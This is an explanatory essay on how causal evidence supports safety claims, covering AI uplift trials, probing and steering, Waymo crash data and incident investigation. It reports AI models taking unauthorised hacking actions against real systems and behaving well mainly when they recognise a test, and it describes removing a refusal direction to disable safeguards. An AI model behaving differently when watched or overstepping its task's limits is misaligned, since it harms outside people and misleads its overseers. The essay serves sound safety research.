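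Models working alone often beat the participants who were using them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends including a model-only condition in every uplift study, because without one experimenters can't tell whether a person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. In this study, the models' better performance alone suggests that participants got less out of them than a skilled user could, so the figure of 4.16 may understate what skilled users would gain.

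*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two results and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned people to digital or physical work. The trials also differed in their participants and outcomes, and a ratio of test scores isn't on the same scale as a ratio of completed experiments.

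### What developers conclude from uplift trials

Developers have often based their decisions on smaller trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier ones, including a 2024 comparison of 15 teams that found no significant uplift (p = 0.64) and an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift. In a later Anthropic trial, the uplift ratios were 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. A rough estimate can be enough to justify a precaution, since an unnecessary precaution only causes users some inconvenience.

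An estimate that is meant to reassure has to be more precise. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's new model, Beam, or Moonshot's Kimi K3. Comparing the two is a reasonable way to judge what Beam's release would add to the risk. But Reflection also cites the small sample and a significant outlier in concluding that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", when a small sample is a reason to draw no conclusion. If ten people use a model and none of them writes a workable plan, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for the robot's crossings. A comparison between two models also can't show that both are harmless, because they could be equally helpful. Reflection acknowledges that nobody tested the plans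 in a laboratory and that the trial covered only one pathogen, and it is running laboratory trials for more capable models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is the developer's account of how it tested the model before release. Anthropic writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore treats the model as if it could, and applies filters and access controls. It judges that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic reaches the same two conclusions in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later.

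Some of the evidence for Mythos 5.1 is only partly experimental. In one exercise, five teams, all with access to the model, planned how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Graders couldn't reliably tell specialists' work from general biologists' work, which suggests that the model made up for much of the difference in expertise. Seven of nine participants also said the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise didn't test that opinion. Including a few teams with only the internet would have shown whether they were right.

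Anthropic assumes that the model could help with known weapons, so it does not need to measure uplift precisely. But the safety argument then depends on the filters and controls, and measuring their effect on misuse requires separate experiments.

### Removing training data or parts of a model

Experimenters can measure the effect of a training ingredient by training two models that differ only in that ingredient. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, training some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had filtered out texts about dangerous biology. The models trained on filtered data did little better than guessing on questions about the subject, but their general abilities hardly differed from those of the other models. They also resisted relearning the subject during 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, unlike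 the model whose dangerous knowledge Łucki and colleagues restored with ten unrelated examples.

A filtered model could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt. The experiment therefore shows how filtering affects the knowledge a model stores, but not how much it hinders an attacker who has a search engine.

For the largest models, this design is too expensive to repeat often. Training starts from random numbers, so even two models trained on identical data differ somewhat. A developer who trains only one model with an ingredient and one without it can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

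Removing part of a finished model takes less computation than training a new one. Researchers replace the output of one component with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and see which abilities suffer. If an ability disappears, the component contributed to it. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because other components may have compensated. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues disabled one layer of a language model and found that later layers partly made up for the loss. Similarly, a robot that normally relies mainly on its camera may still stop in time with the camera unplugged if it also has a radar.

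### Reading activations and changing them

While a network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from these numbers, such as whether a person is in the picture:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and the probe learns the values w and b. A high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not be using it.

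In a warehouse where everybody wears orange overalls, a robot's network might contain one number that tracks human shapes and another that tracks the colour orange. A probe that reads only the second number will detect people almost perfectly. But if the robot's decision to stop depends only on the first number, setting the second to zero won't affect whether it stops. The probe shows that the second number correlates with the presence of people, and setting that number to zero tests whether the robot's behaviour depends on it.

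The two methods also give different results in real models. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as a word's grammatical class from a language model's activations. A probe's accuracy in reading a property didn't predict how much the model's performance fell when they erased that property.

To change a property that isn't stored in a single number, researchers often use the difference between two averages:

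v = average of h on prompts of one kind − average of h on prompts of another kind

h′ = h − α · v

Steering moves a model's activations along a direction v, by an amount set by α. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues used harmful and harmless instructions to find such a direction in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Refusal in these models therefore depends on that direction, although the experiment doesn't show how the models detect harmful requests.

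### Whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 2026 Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test. Newer models behaved better in follow-up work. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagreed about the reason. It could be better training or a greater awareness of being tested, either of which would produce the same good scores.

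Researchers can use steering to check whether a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. If they weaken the model's representation of being in a test and it still behaves well, recognising the test probably wasn't the reason.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was becoming more aware of tests during training, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* devotes a section to this evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. Before the model's release in 2025, Anthropic researchers subtracted a test-awareness vector from its activations, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*. If each figure came from 100 runs, chance alone would produce such a difference less than one time in a hundred. The 0% rate therefore depended at least partly on something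 that subtracting the vector removed.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, a critical commentary on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that suppressing test awareness again increased misaligned behaviour, most of all cooperation with human misuse and obedience to harmful system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model). According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the April card for Claude Mythos Preview also covers both detecting test awareness that the model doesn't mention and then suppressing it.

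Detecting a model's awareness of being tested, without suppressing it, is less informative. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into plain-language descriptions. In some transcripts, these suggested that the model silently took the situation for a test and behaved well, and in others that it considered the environment fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Awareness may improve behaviour in one situation and worsen it in another. Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning, so they also can't show how common either pattern is.

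cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar criticism of the card for Mythos 5.2, published in November. Anthropic reported test awareness in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. To be included in the 43%, a transcript needs a score of at least 6 out of 10 from another model, which judges whether the awareness influenced a concrete choice. That is a causal judgement, but the judging model makes it by reading about a single run. It can't observe what Mythos 5.2 would have done in the same situation without the awareness.

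### Rival explanations and unnatural states

A successful intervention can have more than one explanation. Test prompts are often more dramatic than real conversations and more often invite wrongdoing, so a vector built from the difference between the two may represent general caution as well as recognition of a test. Removing either one would increase misbehaviour. If the increase comes from removing test recognition, the 0% score was misleading, but if it comes from removing caution, the score may have been accurate, because the model will still have that caution when people use it.

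The difficulty remains even when researchers can list every candidate explanation. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues did this for networks small enough to allow it, which computed simple logical functions. Many explanations passed the usual tests, including some that contradicted each other.

Researchers can try to distinguish between the rival explanations by looking for situations where they predict different results. In a conversation that the model already treats as real, subtracting the vector should make little difference if it represents test recognition, but should make the model behave worse if it represents caution. Researchers can also build several vectors from different sets of prompts and compare their effects with those of random vectors of equal length.

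Another reply, which Méloux and colleagues suggest, is that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts the system's behaviour and lets people control it. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. Arditi's experiment shows that anyone who can edit an open model can switch off its refusals, whatever the direction represents. But to argue that good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising tests, a developer needs to know what the vector represents.

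The other common objection is that an alteration can push a network into a state that no real input would produce. Suppose the activations along a test-awareness direction average 5 on test prompts and 2 in ordinary conversations. Subtracting 3 on the test prompts lowers their average to 2, a level that is common in ordinary use. Subtracting 10 lowers it to −5, which no real input produces, so any strange behaviour that follows may come from disrupting the network and have nothing to do with tests.

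Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping changes within the normal range, or by inserting activations that the model produced on another real input. They can also check that the altered model still performs ordinary tasks as well as before. These precautions don't remove the problem entirely, since two activations can each be normal while their combination never occurs. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that a change can even produce the expected behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway, an effect they called an "interpretability illusion". Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that, by the same standard, some intuitively correct explanations would count as illusions.

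A more practical reply is to test the method on a model whose behaviour in deployment is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write a harmless kind of annotation in its code during tests but not in deployment. Steering made the model behave during tests as it did in deployment. Because the experimenters already knew what that behaviour was, they could confirm that steering had recovered it and hadn't merely disturbed the model. Behaviour deliberately trained into a model may be easier to switch off than behaviour that arose by itself, so this result doesn't guarantee that the method works on Sonnet 4.5.

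### From an effect to a failure rate

An experiment can measure how often a system fails in each condition tested, but not how often those conditions occur in use. The 8% for Sonnet 4.5 is a share of test scenarios that researchers designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it doesn't estimate how often users will encounter misbehaviour. In the warehouse, the extra percentage point applies to difficult crossings on wet floors, and the team needs records of ordinary working days to find out how often those occur.

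Uplift ratios have the same limitation. The number of additional successful attacks is roughly

attempts × success rate without the model × (uplift − 1)

and an uplift trial measures neither the number of attempts nor the success rate of people who have to find their own laboratory. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped one. If almost nobody could succeed without a model, even a large ratio might add few attacks. With enough attempts, a ratio of 1.4 could be serious.

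Experiments also leave some conditions untested, and the later history of scurvy shows the harm this can do. From the 1790s the Royal Navy issued lemon juice, and the disease almost disappeared from its ships. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, on the theory that the acid prevented scurvy. Lime juice contains much less vitamin C, and processing destroyed some of it. Ships had become faster, so hardly anyone noticed the difference until scurvy broke out on an Arctic expedition in 1875.

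The 2025 laboratory trial likewise tested models from that summer. Its upper limit of 2.62 doesn't apply to models that no longer suggest the wrong DNA fragments. A developer could check within days whether a new model gives better advice on which fragments to use. Measuring how much more novices achieve with that advice would take another laboratory trial with new participants.

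## Records from deployed systems and incident investigations

Once a system is in ordinary use, its operator can count how often it causes harm without guessing how common each condition will be. But the operator no longer controls the comparison. For example, trips aren't randomly assigned to human drivers or robotaxis, so a difference in crash rates may come from differences in the streets, the hours, the vehicles or how crashes are reported. Confounders like these made speed limiters look dangerous in the robot fleet.

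### Waymo and human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer. That implies about 183 crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers. The count includes any crash that injured someone inside or outside the taxi, regardless of who was at fault.

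| Area | Million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human benchmark starts from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and count only passenger vehicles. They raise the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. They also adjust for location, since crowded districts have more crashes and taxis go where the customers are:

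benchmark = Σ_z (human crash rate in area z) × (share of Waymo's miles in area z)

The analyst who studied the speed limiters weighted each type of hall by its share of the whole fleet. Waymo weights each area by the miles its taxis drive there, so the result estimates what human drivers would have done on those streets, not what would happen if the taxis replaced every car in the city.

The benchmark also has to count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. An analyst who compared the first figure with a robotaxi's one crash in 100 miles would wrongly conclude that the robotaxi was twice as dangerous.

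Waymo calculates 95% intervals from the number of crashes. With 183 crashes, the interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. This interval covers chance variation in the crash count but not errors in the benchmark, and Waymo acknowledges that it has no straightforward interval for the under-reporting estimate. Dropping the under-reporting correction would lower the reduction to about 74%. The result also depends on the benchmark for San Francisco, which accounts for over half of the expected human crashes but less than a third of the miles. Halving that benchmark would lower the overall reduction to about 76%.

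Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths, from about 58 expected crashes to three. The interval is wider, roughly 85% to 99%, because there were so few crashes. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes the company as saying its taxis are "more than 10 times safer" than the average human driver. That fits the estimate for serious injuries, but the ratio of expected to actual crashes is less than six for injuries of any severity.

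Waymo does not yet publish a comparison with human drivers for deaths alone. Human drivers in the same cities are in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo's taxis have driven. If the taxis were no safer than human drivers, they would still have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance.

### Other explanations for the difference

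Confounders could explain the whole gap only if they made the human benchmark 5.6 times too high. An effect that large seems unlikely from any of the differences that critics and Waymo have raised.

Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because its figures for human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if the taxis do more of their driving then, the comparison makes them look worse than they are. An empty taxi has nobody inside to injure, which favours Waymo. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set them off also fell by 82%. Newer cars have better brakes and warning systems, but *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of the latest vehicles, close to the 92% reduction relative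 to drivers in general.

The pattern of crashes also suggests that the software is responsible for the low rates. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, but front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%. Software can stop a taxi from running into the car ahead, but has less influence over the driver behind. If quiet streets were the cause instead, this difference would have no obvious explanation.

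Waymo's employees did much of the research behind these figures, so an independent check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. They read descriptions of crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they counted 64 Waymo crashes that met this test, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's taxis rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

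The two studies agree less well on individual cities. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give a human injury rate of 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's study gives 6.71. The lower estimate covers the wider urban area and does not correct for under-reporting or for which streets the taxis use. Teoh and colleagues still found that the taxis had 76% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, but the size of the benefit depends on the adjustments.

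In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) argued in January that the question was open and that there are many better ways to prevent road deaths. Another critic complained that nobody has the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that anyone can download the crash records and that outsiders have found occasional errors in them. The case that Waymos are safer is now the stronger one for injuries on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities. Zipper's doubt is still reasonable for deaths and for other companies, which don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which lets it include those companies but can't give crash rates.

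Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* objects instead to the standard of comparison, because average human performance includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo also compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road, but only in simulation, because nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state. Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate lower than that of human drivers does not by itself make a deployment "safe". Waymo agrees, and leaves the question of "safe enough" to its written safety case.

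### An average rate and a closed lane

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that another appeared to try to get past a police traffic break. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*) and later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

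The 82% figure does not contradict the DMV, because it excludes freeways and counts crashes. A car can drive through a work zone at speed without hitting anyone.

Even a comparison that included freeways could miss such a hazard. Suppose one mile in 100,000 runs past a closure, and the taxis' injury crash rate there is 100 times their average. Waymo's record would include about 2,700 such miles, and about 0.2 of its 183 injury crashes would be expected to happen on them. The average would hardly change, and there would probably be no crash to investigate, even though construction workers spend their whole shift where the risk is highest.

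Failures like these can also cluster. The Washington Times (2026) gives the dates of 13 earlier entries into freeway work zones: one on 11 April and five on 19 April near Phoenix, and seven on 18 May in the San Francisco area. Cars running the same software may all misread a row of cones on the same night, whereas a human driver usually makes that mistake alone. Waymo's intervals treat crashes as independent, which is reasonable for ordinary collisions but not for errors that a whole fleet can share.

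### Indicators that a claim has failed

An operator who waits for crashes will learn of some hazards too late. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement that shows whether a claim in the assurance argument still holds. Locherer and colleagues contrast SPIs with ordinary performance measures, such as the share of people detected. In their example, the SPI for a person detector counts missed detections in successive frames and signals a violation after, say, five in a row.

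The number makes sense if the argument assumes that misses are independent. A detector that misses a person in 5% of frames should then miss five frames in a row about three times in ten million frames. If the warehouse robot misses five in a row twice in its first 10,000 frames, the assumption is almost certainly false, even if its detection rate is still exactly 95%. The SPI has refuted a premise of the safety argument without anyone being hurt.

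A large fleet would set off this alarm regularly even if the argument were sound. A thousand robots that each process 100,000 frames of people a day should produce about 30 such runs daily, so the operator needs to monitor how often they happen. A robot also can't count people it never detected, so something else has to reveal the misses, such as a second sensor, a later frame in which the person appears, or a staff member who reviews the recordings. The indicator will still omit anyone whom all of these sources miss.

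A simple SPI for a robotaxi would be the number of times it enters a closed lane. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports that Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the problem in late April, after six entries, and met again in May after seven more. The company then restricted freeway driving while its engineers looked for the root cause. If it had suspended freeway rides after the first six entries, the seven in May would not have happened. However, a strict threshold also stops the service for errors that turn out to be harmless.

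### From a violation to a revised argument

After a violation, Locherer and colleagues require a root-cause or safety analysis that leads to system updates. In the meantime, the affected claim no longer has support, so the operator should stop relying on it, for instance by keeping the cars off freeways.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the federal road safety agency in June, attributes the spring incidents to one or both of two errors: the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or it didn't recognise the construction zone. The first error, such as swerving into a recognised closure to avoid a lorry, calls for different priorities, and the second calls for better perception.

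The usual test for a cause is whether the incident would have happened without it. That test can fail when either of two errors is enough to cause the incident. For example, a self-driving car might enter a closed road after failing to detect the closure, when its flawed priorities would have led it to enter anyway. Correcting only one error would not have kept the car out, so each would seem irrelevant on its own. Engineers therefore need to replay the recorded sensor data with each error corrected separately and then with both corrected.

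KQED reports that the November incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The repair may have fixed only one of the errors, or the new closure may have exposed another. In either case, the causal claim that the corrective actions had worked was wrong.

The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates that its correction works. By the calculation used for the warehouse robot, passing 300 varied closures without an error would support a failure rate below 1% per closure, but passing the same closure 300 times would be much weaker evidence. Waymo also needs to explain in its revised argument why the earlier hazard analysis and tests missed the problem, since the same gap may have hidden others.

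### Causal evidence from a single case

To answer a counterfactual question, accident investigators establish what happened from the evidence, change one factor, and work out what would have followed with everything else the same. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking, so the US National Transportation Safety Board asked what would have happened with it switched on. Volvo simulated the crash with the braking on, using 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

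The investigators also found that an attentive safety operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. Either change might have saved her life, so it makes no sense to assign each cause a percentage of the accident, and a company can act on both causes.

An investigator's conclusion about cause also depends on which change they consider. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes a Waymo taxi that hit a child near a school in January 2026. The child ran out from behind a parked vehicle, and the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo said that, based on its simulation, a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. Federal investigators opened an inquiry.

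One could instead ask whether the taxi's own speed was a cause. At constant braking, stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so the distance in which the taxi slowed from 17 to 6 mph would have been enough to stop it from √(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph. If it had been driving just below that speed and had started braking at the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the child. This answer and Waymo's can both be correct, because the simulation is relevant to whether the taxi was better than a person, and this calculation to whether it should drive more slowly past schools.

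A single case can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how common it is. Investigators also start from failures, and this can mislead them about causes. Suppose every car that entered a road closure had a lorry in the next lane. Before concluding that the lorries were a cause, engineers should check how many of the cars that passed the closure safely also had one beside them.

### Incidents during AI tests

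In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, on the grounds that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

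These conclusions rest on different kinds of support. Investigators can establish what a model did from logs. They don't need an experiment to show that the configuration mistake was a cause, because the models couldn't have reached outside systems without a connection. The claim that the models discounted the evidence is an inference about why they carried on. Their written reasoning can support it, but a model's account of its reasons may omit what caused its choice.

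The finding about concealment is based on only four independent incidents. Even if reviewers would have noticed every attempt at concealment, the finding is consistent with a model that conceals its actions in up to 53% of such incidents.

Unlike road accident investigators, AI developers can restart a model from the moment before it went wrong. They could remove the statement that the environment is a simulation, or make the signs of a real system more obvious, and run each version a hundred times. Repeated runs also let them estimate a rate, which they can't do from a single incident. For example, the 9 unauthorised runs out of 43 in the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 imply a rate of about 21% for that test (95% interval 10% to 36%).

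Because a model's output is partly random, reruns show how a change affects the probability of an action, but not whether it would have changed the outcome of the original run. Reruns must also take place in a sealed environment, and the model may detect this and behave differently.

### Whether to learn from staged deployment

A company that deploys in stages starts with few vehicles or users and expands if the results are good. Field data gradually take over from the assumptions in the original argument. Actuaries have long used a formula for this:

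estimate = Z × (rate observed in the field) + (1 − Z) × (rate assumed beforehand), with Z = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the distance driven, and k reflects how much trust the earlier assumption deserves. Suppose simulation predicts two injury crashes per million miles in a new city, the fleet's actual rate is 0.7, and k is 3 million miles. After one million miles, Z is 0.25 and the estimate is about 1.7. After 27 million, Z is 0.9 and the estimate is about 0.8. A move from streets to freeways brings Z back towards zero, because the street miles are not direct evidence about freeway driving.

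Deploying a system in small stages limits the harm if an assumption is wrong. Teoh and colleagues report that Waymo drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, compared with 20.9 million in 2024. If the first cars had been ten times as dangerous as human drivers there, they would have had only one or two injury crashes that year. But 74,000 miles without an injury crash would have ruled out only injury-crash rates above about 20 times the human rate. Evidence that the first stage is safe therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as simulation or driving with a safety operator.

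Opponents object that this exposes people to risk before the evidence exists. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes one who compares public roads with a drug trial, where a company can't excuse a death by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That is a reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't answer the objection, because it assumes that the cars are already somewhat safer, which the first stage is supposed to test.

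Drug companies test new medicines on people, in stages, before they know whether the medicines work, but patients consent and an independent board can usually stop the trial. Pedestrians and construction workers never agree to take part in a robotaxi's first year. Regulators can't get consent from everyone on a street, but they can require limits on each stage, published mileage and a stopping rule that the company doesn't control. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the current federal data system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

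With those protections, the case for staged release is good when failures are frequent enough to count and each one does limited harm. It is much weaker for catastrophic misuse of an AI model. A few hundred vetted users won't include many attackers, so a first month without incidents provides little evidence about the safety of a public release. If the developer then publishes the model's parameters, it can't recall the copies as Waymo recalled its cars.
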